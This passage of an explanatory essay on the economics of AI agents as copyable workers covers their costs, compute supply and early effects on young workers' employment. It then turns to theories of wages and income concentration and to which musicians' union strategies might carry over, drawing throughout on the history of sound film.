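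Some losses would be hard to find even in a good count of jobs. The Los Angeles producer Yannick "Thurz" Koffi and his collaborators used Suno to make snippets in the styles of different eras, then built new tracks from them instead of sampling old songs. No musician lost a booking, but the owners of old recordings, and perhaps the people who played on them, could lose the fees that samples can earn.

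## Costs, supply and early job effects of copyable AI workers

Outside entertainment, the closest thing to a copyable AI worker is an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks and uses a computer much as a person would. Companies already pay for agents to write software, analyse data and answer customers. Unlike a record, an agent costs a noticeable amount each time somebody uses it. So far, agents seem to have reduced hiring of young people in some kinds of office work, with little visible effect on older workers or on pay.

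### What a firm copies

Every instance of a model starts with the same trained skill, but a firm that uses AI agents usually adds its own knowledge, such as a manual, samples of good work and notes on past mistakes. The firm prepares these once, and every instance can read them.

Suppose an experienced insurance clerk who earns $50 an hour spends 40 hours writing a manual on how the firm handles claims and testing an agent on old cases. This costs $2,000, or $2 per instance if the firm runs 1,000 instances of the agent. If the clerk instead spent 40 hours training each of 1,000 new clerks, that time would cost $2 million. But all the instances share any errors in the manual, and what one instance learns during a job is lost unless somebody saves it for the others.

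Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* extends the idea to a whole company. Patel imagines a Google that copies its best engineers and teams and replaces 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central AI absorbs what the copies learn and produces new, specialised copies. Human experts can spend decades learning what their predecessors already knew, so Patel expects a firm that pools its workers' knowledge to improve much faster than one staffed by people.

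Patel writes that one more copy of a top engineer would cost "pennies", which may be true of starting the copy. But he also says that filling a role would cost whatever the AI's compute costs, and that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running the central AI. Compute would therefore still be scarce in the company he describes, even though skill would not be.

The essay assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can, and today's agents are not that capable. Patel also warns that a very large company that plans everything internally can lose track of what customers want, so it still needs profits and losses to test its plans. Shareholders would also struggle to supervise AI managers who know far more than they do.

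One of Patel's readers objected that replacing an engineer also takes a customer away from other businesses, including those that advertise on Google. This loss gives a single company little reason to keep its staff, because its employees are a tiny share of its market. It would matter much more if most companies replaced their workers at once.

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, the economist Luis Garicano (2025) describes a more immediate obstacle, which he calls the packaging cost of turning a messy need into a task that an AI system can attempt. Somebody has to specify the job, supply the right data and verify the result. A thousand copies of an excellent engineer need a thousand well-defined tasks, and if packaging a task costs more than the result is worth, the extra copies have nothing useful to do.

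### What agents can do so far

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly six in ten projects, so a client would need somebody to find and fix the failures.

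In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that when its researchers gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent of them without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates probably overstate what agents could do across all of OpenAI's research, because people tend to hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage.

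Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes a stricter test in *Our latest work*. In November 2026 it tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

Agents that work through a computer also cannot do physical tasks. Epoch AI used an earlier model to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that a person could do about 34 per cent of them remotely. But the top five tasks could all be done remotely in only 13 per cent of occupations. These agents could therefore take over parts of many jobs, but relatively few entire jobs.

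### How many agents the hardware can run

The supply of chips and electricity limits how many AI workers can run at once. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many people's work OpenAI's hardware could do. It put the company's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It then worked out a person's daily equivalent in two ways:

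- People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On this basis OpenAI could supply about 80 million workers.
- OpenAI's model GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens for software tasks that would fill a person's working day. On this basis it could supply 2.4 million to 24 million.

Combining the two gave a central estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

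Newer estimates cover the whole world. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, base their estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, they estimate that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million of the most capable agents at once. Because agents can work nights and weekends, each can work 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week.

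| Estimate | Hardware counted | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI only | 7 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) | Worldwide, early 2026 | 6.8 million |
| Li and Bye, top models | Worldwide, memory shipped 2025–27 | 140 million to 700 million |
| Li and Bye, a cheaper model | Same | 8 billion |

The first two figures agree only by coincidence, since one covers a single company and the other the world. The last two measure the hours agents run, not how much they accomplish. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If demand for agents grows more slowly than the hardware, many of these hours will go unused, and delays in building data centres could postpone others.

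*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* argues that electricity is a less immediate constraint at modest levels of use, but could also become a limit if AI did work equivalent to half the world's labour.

For now, demand is growing very quickly where agents are most useful. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the growth in spending there. Doubling every month multiplies use about 4,000 times in a year. The world's capacity to run agents grew only 4.6 times in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, so OpenAI's growth cannot continue at that rate for long. While compute is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, which makes it easier for people to compete with agents.

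Much of what customers pay for agents goes to compute suppliers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A cinema owner bought sound equipment outright, whereas a firm that uses agents usually rents them from a developer that keeps control of the model.

### What an acceptable result costs

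Suppose a buyer can get an acceptable result from an agent at a total cost of *c*, counting compute and checking. A person who does the same task cannot charge more than *c* for long, because buyers will switch. This limit falls when compute gets cheaper, agents fail less often or checking takes less time.

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared an engineer who earned $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging with GPT-5, which could do the same task for $1 to $10. That comparison leaves out failures and checking. If an attempt costs *a* in compute and *r* in review, and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is

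*c* = (*a* + *r*) ÷ *p*

because it takes 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average.

An engineer who earns $75 an hour would cost $225 for a three-hour task. An agent's attempt would use $30 of compute, at the top of Epoch AI's 2025 range for three hours' work. This is still a reasonable price for a leading agent. Li and Bye estimate that if a fifth of the new compute served paying customers at current list prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Spread over a fifth of their agents running nonstop, that revenue comes to between $9 and $92 an hour per agent.

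The success rates below are the three OpenAI reported for its own research. The engineer who checks each attempt also earns $75 an hour.

| Success rate | Cost per success, 20-minute check | Cost per success, one-hour check |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | $70 | $133 |
| 46% | $120 | $228 |
| 25% | $220 | $420 |

At a 46 per cent success rate with quick checks, the ceiling is $120, and an engineer who matched it would earn $40 an hour instead of $75. With one-hour checks, the agent costs $228, slightly more than the engineer. If compute became ten times cheaper, this would fall only to $170, because most of that cost is the reviewer's time.

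The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, but an agent that fails a task once may well fail it again. If the agent gets one attempt at each task and a person does the ones it fails, the average cost with a 20-minute check is $30 + $25 + 0.54 × $225 = $176.50. That is still cheaper than using only people, but the saving is much smaller than in the table.

The table also keeps the reviewer's pay fixed at $75 an hour. If the same engineers do the work and check it, a fall in their pay makes checking cheaper, which lowers the ceiling on their pay again. With 20-minute checks and a 46 per cent success rate, their pay would settle at about $29 an hour. Engineers who could earn $50 an hour in other work would leave before pay fell that far.

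The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year on a different set of tests. Buyers who keep moving to the newest model save less, because much of the progress in AI has come from models that cost more to run. Translation may be especially exposed to cheap compute, because GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than would be expected from the time a person spends thinking.

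Competition between agents may push their prices down towards *c*. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes a simulated freelance market in which AI agents bid for work. When the agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they kept undercutting one another. In a separate comparison of models, the one that won the most work bid an average of 55 per cent of the client's budget.

Radiology shows that the ceiling may not apply when AI does only part of a job well. By 2017 an AI model was beating radiologists on some tests of reading scans, yet Garicano reports that both demand for radiologists and their wages are at record levels. Hospitals need somebody to handle unusual cases and take legal responsibility, and much of a radiologist's value lies in communicating with others about a patient's care.

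### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied American employment using payroll records from a fixed group of firms, covering 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees a month between January 2021 and June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could take on, and measured the change in employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

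The number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose about 10 per cent in the other three. This left 19 per cent fewer young workers in exposed jobs than if their numbers had grown as fast as in the other jobs, up from 15 per cent fewer in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4 per cent, against 6 per cent for the whole sample.

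Firms made the change mainly by hiring fewer young people. Dismissals and resignations fell in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Anthropic's model Claude, and was flat or rising where they mostly use Claude to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may best replace textbook knowledge, which is much of what beginners offer, while experienced workers also know things nobody has written down.

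*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment has changed no differently at firms that use AI intensively than at other firms.

Base pay in the American study moved much less than employment, and starting pay for young workers was not clearly related to exposure to AI. American theatres also responded to sound film at first by cutting jobs rather than pay. The payroll data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so some pay cuts may not show up. Employers may also be slow to cut wages, so pay could still fall later.

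### Could something else explain the gap?

In a regression, employment of young workers fell 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. Higher interest rates and technology firms' cutbacks after heavy hiring during the pandemic don't seem to explain much of this decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them left the estimate almost unchanged. Leaving out computer occupations also made almost no difference, and leaving out technology firms reduced the estimate only slightly.

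Education is a more serious alternative explanation for the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. In a second sample it fell from 19 points to 6, too small to distinguish from zero. If graduates had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figures are better estimates of AI's effect. But AI may affect graduates because it does the kind of work they learn to do at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of that effect.

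During the pandemic, employment of young people in exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed jobs. The gain reached about 13 points by mid-2020 and had disappeared by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Relative employment then fell about another 17 points. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the decline before ChatGPT but not most of the decline afterward.

Remote work is harder to rule out, because many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home, where new staff may be harder to train. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link with AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, the link remained.

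The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national effect because it has too many large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 its gap was 13.2 points, compared with 2.2 points in a national census survey, where the margin of error included zero. That comparison ends before agents could do much freelance or research work, so it cannot show what has happened since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

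### Programmers and freelancers

Employment of software developers in the United States has fallen, but AI is only one of several possible causes. Using its parent company's payroll records, ADP Research found that the country employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. ChatGPT had existed for only the last 14 months of that period. A change in tax law in 2022 also stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately, which may have discouraged hiring.

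Pay grew somewhat faster for the youngest developers than for older ones after ChatGPT appeared, although the difference later shrank. This could have happened without employers valuing beginners more, because when firms stop hiring their lowest-paid developers, the average pay of those who remain goes up even if nobody gets a rise.

Freelancers should face the price ceiling sooner than employees, because a client can switch to an agent for the next job without dismissing anyone. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites a 2024 study by Yiu and colleagues, who found that freelancers responded to generative AI by applying for a wider range of work. Results from the simulated market suggest why that might help. When every job needed the same skill, a few AI agents took most of the work, and the Gini coefficient was 0.70 (0 means equal shares). With 64 kinds of job, it fell to 0.24 because different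 agents could do well at different kinds. But a person who moves to a new kind of work is safe only until agents learn to do it too.

### Studies that find little effect

Unemployment among young graduates has not risen significantly, although the payroll study might suggest that it would. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to examine graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. They found no significant rise in unemployment compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

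The two results can both be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a shop job is missing from the exposed occupations but is not unemployed. In the payroll sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 per cent. Some of Washington's dismissed cinema musicians had likewise moved into worse-paid work outside music. The household survey also has few people in each age and occupation group, so it could miss a moderate effect.

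Other studies raise doubts about timing. *In AI-exposed jobs, only the youngest workers are losing ground* (2026) cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no clear link between AI exposure and employment or unemployment up to August 2025. It also cites a New York Fed study of job advertisements, which found that demand for exposed roles began to fall before ChatGPT appeared. The Yale result is more than a year old, and agents have improved greatly since.

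More recent signs are mixed. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment in the occupations highly exposed to AI grew 0.1 per cent in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1 per cent in the least exposed. Wilkins's *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (2026) describes an analyst's finding that productivity growth in the three industries that use AI most had risen from 2.2 to 5.0 per cent since 2022. Output per worker also rises when a firm cuts staff and keeps its output the same, so faster productivity growth does not necessarily mean that AI is helping firms produce more.

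Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6 per cent had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent thought AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. People do not always know why an employer let them go, so the 3 per cent could be too high or too low. The question also misses the main change in the payroll records, because young people who were never hired did not lose a job.

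## Which effects on employment, pay and concentration carry over to AI workers

It is too early to tell from the 2026 job figures whether AI workers will affect other occupations the way recordings affected musicians. But recordings changed jobs and pay only under certain conditions, and AI meets some of those conditions better than others.

### Jobs where buyers want only the result

The number of musicians employed in American theatres fell from over 19,000 to 4,100 in five years because soundtracks supplied everything the owners had been paying orchestras for, and audiences kept buying tickets. Jobs could disappear that fast only because customers cared little about who did the work and the machine did all of it.

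Much office work meets the first condition, since few customers care who translates a manual or checks an invoice. Agents meet the second only for some tasks, and even the best fell short on nearly six in ten freelance projects in November 2026.

When a machine can do part of a job, the effect on workers depends on which part it does. *Beyond Job Displacement*, by Autor and Thompson, compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over during the past four decades. Accounting software did the filing and simple arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with problems that fewer people could solve. Their wages rose 39 per cent and their number fell 32 per cent. Inventory systems did the tracking and pricing, the hardest part of a stock clerk's job, so more people could do the rest. Stock clerks' wages fell 13 per cent and their number rose 175 per cent.

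Accounting clerks' total earnings (pay multiplied by employment) fell by about 5 per cent (1.39 × 0.68 = 0.95), while inventory clerks' total earnings rose to 2.4 times their earlier level (0.87 × 2.75). Other changes, such as the growth of online shopping, probably explain some of this. Still, the number of a job's tasks that AI can do is a poor predictor of what will happen to the people in it.

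Recordings replaced the whole of a pit musician's job, leaving no harder or easier part for the musician to do. Fast job losses are therefore very likely wherever an AI agent can finish most of a job alone and customers don't care who does it. Where agents can do only part of a job, the history of music is a poor guide, even to whether pay will rise or fall.

### New work, and how long people can keep it

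Recording also created work. Hollywood cast more actors after the change to sound, because demand for films grew and every film needed a cast. AI will have the same effect only if extra output needs extra people. If AI takes over a share *a* of the labour in each piece of work, sales have to grow to 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times their old level to keep everyone employed:

- If AI does half the labour, sales must double.
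- If it does 90 per cent, sales must grow tenfold.
- If it does everything, no growth in sales is enough.

OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* rates more than 900 occupations on what AI can do, how much the job needs a human, and how much demand grows when the price falls.

People may also move into work that doesn't exist yet. About 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson, who see no reason to think the supply of new expertise will run out. But for most of those years, machines could only follow written instructions. AI learns from examples, so it can pick up skills that people cannot put into words, and it may learn a new occupation soon after people do.

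Suppose each year brings new kinds of work equal to 1 per cent of all employment. If only people can do each kind for its first 60 years, such work eventually makes up 60 per cent of employment, but that share is only 5 per cent if AI learns each kind within five years. Autor and Thompson mention chess, where for a short time a person and a computer playing together could beat either one alone, until computers improved so much that a person's help no longer made them play better.

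Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. New kinds of work will almost certainly appear, but they will probably protect people from displacement for less time than new work did after earlier inventions, except where the work needs a human body or a particular person. Recording did not pose this problem because a record could not learn to play new music.

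### Who earns from making the first copy

Sound film left musicians about 200 studio jobs, which paid ten times what a pit player earned. Those jobs lasted because each new film needed another recording session and few players were good enough. An AI model also depends on human work, but after training it can produce new work without the people whose writing or code it learned from, so most of them don't get the repeat work that studio musicians did.

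The people who build models are closer to the studio players. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three groups:

- **Replaceable workers**, such as translators and routine coders, have to match the price of AI. Their wages fall as AI gets cheaper.
- **Builders**, such as machine learning engineers, are scarce both in AI firms and elsewhere. Their wages rise faster than the economy grows.
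- **Everyone else**, such as doctors and teachers, uses AI without building it or competing with it. Their wages grow in line with the economy.

In the equations, the ratio of builders' pay to replaceable workers' pay is proportional to *A*^(1/*b*) as long as firms still use both AI and replaceable workers for the same tasks. Here *A* is the productivity of AI production and *b* is the builders' share of its cost. If builders account for half the cost, doubling *A* quadruples the ratio. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of workers in either group.

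In the model, AI firms always need builders. That is less true than it was, since agents now do some of OpenAI's research tasks unaided. A small, highly paid group of builders is likely for now, but if agents learn to do research, builders will become replaceable too.

### Whether wages fall with the price of compute

If an agent can do a person's job, that person cannot charge much more than the agent costs. How far this lowers pay across the economy depends on what is still scarce. Garicano distinguishes three cases:

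| Case | What is scarce | Who gains most | What happens to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little compute for the work available | Compute | Owners of compute | Everyone has work |
| Plenty of compute, and AI can work alone | Tasks worth doing | Whoever controls the tasks | People who know less than the AI lose their jobs |
| Plenty of compute, but each task needs a person | Human time | Workers | Everyone has work, and pay gaps narrow |

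Suppose an AI agent attempts one problem an hour and solves 60 per cent of them, and each solution is worth $100. An attempt then earns $60 on average, and packaging the problem for the agent costs $20. As long as packaging costs less than an attempt earns, firms keep creating tasks until compute is scarce, and an hour of compute rents for $60 − $20 = $40.

Suppose a person can solve half the problems and asks an agent for help with the rest. If each request uses six minutes of compute, help costs an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × $40 = $2 an hour, and the person earns $38. In this model, a worker who knows less than the AI earns slightly less than the price of compute, so scarce compute protects wages only while it stays expensive. If packaging cost $50, compute would rent for $10 and the person would earn $9.50. If packaging cost $60 or more, nobody would create new tasks, and this person would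 have no work once agents had filled the existing ones.

Garicano concludes that people become redundant only if AI works without them, there is more compute than work for it, and packaging is expensive. The third condition may matter less than it seems. In the model, firms can create any number of equally valuable tasks at the same cost. In practice, with enough chips, each new task would probably be worth less than the last, so the prices of compute and labour could fall even if packaging stayed cheap.

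*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, considers machines that can do all work, including making more machines. In the past, machines needed people to use them, so extra machines raised wages but were of little use without extra workers. The share of national income going to owners of capital has therefore stayed between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries.

Suppose 100 machines earn their owners $10 each, or $1,000 in total, and the number of machines doubles. If there are no workers to run the extra machines and average earnings fall to $4, the owners receive $800. If the machines need no workers and still earn $9 each, the owners receive $1,800. Trammell expects the owners' share of income to approach 100 per cent in a fully automated economy, though he does not predict when full automation will happen. If some important goods still needed human labour,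 cheap AI could instead increase the workers' share.

These theories disagree mainly about how much necessary work only people will be able to do. Concert halls had to pay quartet players more as factory wages rose, because they could not put on a concert without the players. Pay will probably fall for people whose whole job an AI agent can do, although American payroll records so far show less hiring of young workers rather than lower pay. Wages would collapse generally only if AI could do nearly all the work that people value. Recording never came close to that, so its history is little help in judging how likely such a collapse is.

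### Experts who supervise many agents

Early television raised top entertainers' pay by letting one performer reach a whole city. AI could similarly raise the pay of an expert who leaves routine problems to AI agents and handles only the ones they fail to solve. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs find that AI that can work alone mainly benefits the people who know most. They assume compute is plentiful compared with human time and all AI agents have the same knowledge.

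In the earlier example, suppose an expert needs six minutes for each problem that an agent cannot solve. If agents solve 60 per cent of problems, 25 agents produce ten failures an hour, which fills the expert's time. If the expert can solve 95 per cent of all problems, the value of each agent's hour rises from $60 to $95. That adds $35 × 25 = $875 an hour, which the expert earns if experts are scarcer than compute.

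| Problems that agents solve | Agents per expert | Hourly income of an expert who solves 95% | Hourly income of an expert who solves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | $875 | $750 |
| 80% | 50 | $750 | $500 |
| 90% | 100 | $500 | $70, working alone |

Both experts earn less as the agents improve, but the gap between them widens. In the last row, the better expert earns seven times as much for solving 5 more problems in every 100. This is the superstar effect, because a small difference in skill now applies to 100 agents' work. The effect disappears when agents can also solve 95 per cent of the problems.

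Supervising jobs would be as scarce as studio work. If each agent in the first row replaced one person, there would be one supervising job for every 25 jobs lost.

Ide and Talamàs also find that who loses changes as AI improves. When AI agents know only as much as routine workers, the least knowledgeable people lose because they compete with them. When the agents know as much as experts, the least knowledgeable people gain from cheap expert help, and the weaker experts go back to routine work. AI that can only advise people helps the least knowledgeable most, but the economy produces less than it would if AI could work alone.

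A few experts are likely to gain a lot from AI during the years when agents can do most of a job but still make mistakes that only those experts can correct. This period will last longer in some fields than in others.

### Developers, chip owners and customers

Sherwin Rosen's superstar theory requires that one performer can serve many customers at little extra cost, and that a worse performer is a poor substitute. An AI model may fit this theory better than any worker does, but its owner receives the income.

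AI models largely meet the first condition, within the limits of available compute. In one experiment in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, eight AI models and two simple programs competed for 16 jobs a round, and each could take at most three. The leader won 15 per cent of the work, out of a possible 19 per cent. In another experiment, agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the jobs when they could accept more at once.

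The second condition is weaker because rivals catch up quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Developers of closed models may have better unreleased models, so their real lead could be longer.

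A record company can sell a hit for decades, but an AI developer may have much less time to profit from a model. If a developer spent $1 billion training a model and could charge a premium only until an equal open-weight model appeared 93 days later, it would need to earn nearly $11 million a day above running costs to recover the money. Competition like this passes much of the benefit to buyers through lower prices. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But it cost the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol, so competition among closed models was already holding prices down.

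The best model can still earn a premium on the hardest work. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, many customers keep paying for the most capable model because each new one can do more valuable tasks. The price of a task falls sharply once an open-weight model can do it. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* shows the open-weight DeepSeek V3 matching OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of tests in December 2024, before newer closed models moved ahead.

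If models become interchangeable, the income will go to whoever owns something scarcer. An open-weight model still needs chips and electricity, so the owners of those resources can charge more while compute is short. In Garicano's economic model, when compute is plentiful, the income goes to whoever controls the tasks, such as a firm with loyal customers. Cinema owners were in that position in 1929 because they had the audiences. Several companies were soon selling sound equipment, so much of the money saved on orchestras could stay with the cinema owners or go to filmgoers.

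In Jackson and Kanik's model, replaceable workers keep more of their jobs and pay when a single developer sells AI than when several compete. The single developer charges a higher price, which slows the spread of AI but also reduces the economy's total output.

The owners are also fewer and richer than the workers. The American Gini coefficient, where 0 means equal shares, is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell puts it above 0.9 for shares in public companies, which 42 per cent of Americans do not own at all. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

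AI will probably concentrate income, as recording did, but more among owners than among star workers. It is much harder to predict whether developers, chip owners or firms with many customers will receive most of it.

### Work where the person is part of the purchase

Live music survived recording because many people pay to see performers in person. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) reports that a record 159 million fans attended Live Nation shows in 2025 and that the company's revenue passed $25 billion.

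The same preference protects jobs outside music. A restaurant chain began putting ordering tablets on its tables in 2013, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, according to the Economic Innovation Group. Olive Garden, another chain, provides both a tablet and a waiter. Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* that Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

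In *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment*, the human resources association SHRM lists clients' wish to deal with a person as one of the barriers to displacement. Such a barrier can protect a job even when a machine could do all of it.

The size of this protected sector is uncertain. The Economic Innovation Group's figures for musicians, waiters, cashiers, travel agents and several kinds of sales staff add up to about 11.7 million jobs, or 7.6 per cent of the 154 million in the United States. This total is only a rough guide, because it leaves out the teachers, nurses and therapists whom Imas would include, and it counts cashiers, whom many people would be happy to shop without.

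Imas expects the sector to grow. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on services such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education, and AI could make them richer by making other goods cheap. Imas also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-made one. The bidders seem to have thought anyone could reproduce AI art. The premium for uniqueness helps artists, but it is weaker evidence about nurses or waiters, whose customers are not buying a unique object.

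Higher spending doesn't always create more jobs. Most concert revenue goes to a few stars, partly because amplification lets four musicians play to a stadium. But a waiter or a childcare worker can serve only a few people at a time, so more spending on them should create more jobs.

Demand for human presence will almost certainly survive AI, but it is much less certain that this demand will provide jobs for most of the people who lose other work. Imas does not claim that workers' share of income will not fall.

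### Many occupations at once

Musicians who lost their jobs to sound film could look for work in other occupations that still needed people. The 15,000 theatre jobs that disappeared between 1929 and 1934 were about one in 3,200 of all American jobs. The same share today would be about 48,000 jobs. If AI displaced 1 per cent of the country's 100 million knowledge workers, the loss would be 21 times as large a share of all jobs.

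The government's follow-up in Washington showed that the dismissed musicians still did badly. The Depression made it harder for them to find work, but they were not competing with most of the city's clerks and accountants for the same vacancies.

A broad loss of office jobs would leave many people competing for the same work. If 5 million of them looked for jobs in music, restaurants and sales, which employ 11.7 million people, there would be more than two newcomers for every five existing workers. Employers could then fill vacancies at lower pay, even though AI had not automated those jobs. Jackson and Kanik's replaceable workers similarly find other work but earn less.

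Retraining is also riskier when many occupations are changing. The Economic Innovation Group warns that people whose careers are automated could move into others that are automated soon afterwards. Somebody who trained for two years and then worked for only three before agents could do the job would have gained little from the training. Autor and Thompson add that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose skills have lost value. After the Industrial Revolution began to displace skilled craftsmen, working-class living standards took five decades to start rising.

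If AI displaced workers broadly, demand could fall even for the work people still do. Imas's argument depends on rising incomes, but if a small number of owners received most of the gains, they could not eat enough restaurant meals to employ millions of waiters. The Economic Innovation Group is more optimistic, partly because it thinks a richer country could afford to redistribute income and subsidise low wages, though whether a country would do so depends on its politics.

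The problem is harder for poorer countries. Imas points out that many of them depend on making standard goods for rich countries, and that rich countries could automate that production. Trammell argues that they have been catching up by combining imported machinery with underused labour, and that this would stop working if machines no longer needed workers.

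## Which union strategies carry over to AI workers

If governments do not share the gains from AI on their own initiative, workers will have to win a share themselves. Performers tried five ways of doing this, and each worked only under certain conditions.

| Strategy | What it achieved for performers | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to the public | Three million people backed cinema orchestras, but theatres went on dismissing them | Customers willing to pay more for live players |
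| Refusal to be copied | The ban of 1942–44 won a fee on each record | Control of new recordings, and recording musicians who gave up income for others |
| Hiring quotas | Stations hired staff musicians, briefly in America and for decades in Britain | Few broadcasters, and a law that allowed limits on records |
| A charge on copies | A fund replaced about one lost theatre job in fifty | The threat of another ban, and a legal way to pay people who had never recorded |
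| Consent and payment | Actors can refuse a digital replica or charge for it | An identifiable performer, and studios that bargain together |

### Refusing to train AI models

Record companies needed musicians for every new song, and AI developers also need new human work. They pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write example answers, and others to judge which of two answers is better. They can also use recordings of employees at their computers to train agents to work with office software. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the workers AI replaces also help produce it, since a coder or data analyst can train and check the system that competes with them.

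Workers whose demonstrations train AI would find it much harder than musicians did to withhold their help. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 demonstrations of insurance claims work and a clerk can record 20 a day. Ten clerks could finish the job in ten weeks, so a boycott would fail if just ten of a country's 200,000 claims clerks broke it.

The American Federation of Musicians could bar musicians who broke a boycott from other work. No union has that power over people who supply training data, who often work alone, from home, on short contracts, so they would have little to lose by ignoring a boycott.

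Developers also have a stockpile of text, code and demonstrations they have already collected. In *AI, meet CBA*, Phillips cites a report that the newspaper company McClatchy fed a reporter's feature into a rewriting tool built on Claude, then republished the story without the reporter's byline. If its reporters stopped work, McClatchy could still rewrite old articles, though it would soon run out of news. Bookkeepers have less leverage than reporters because last year's examples of good bookkeeping are still useful for training AI.

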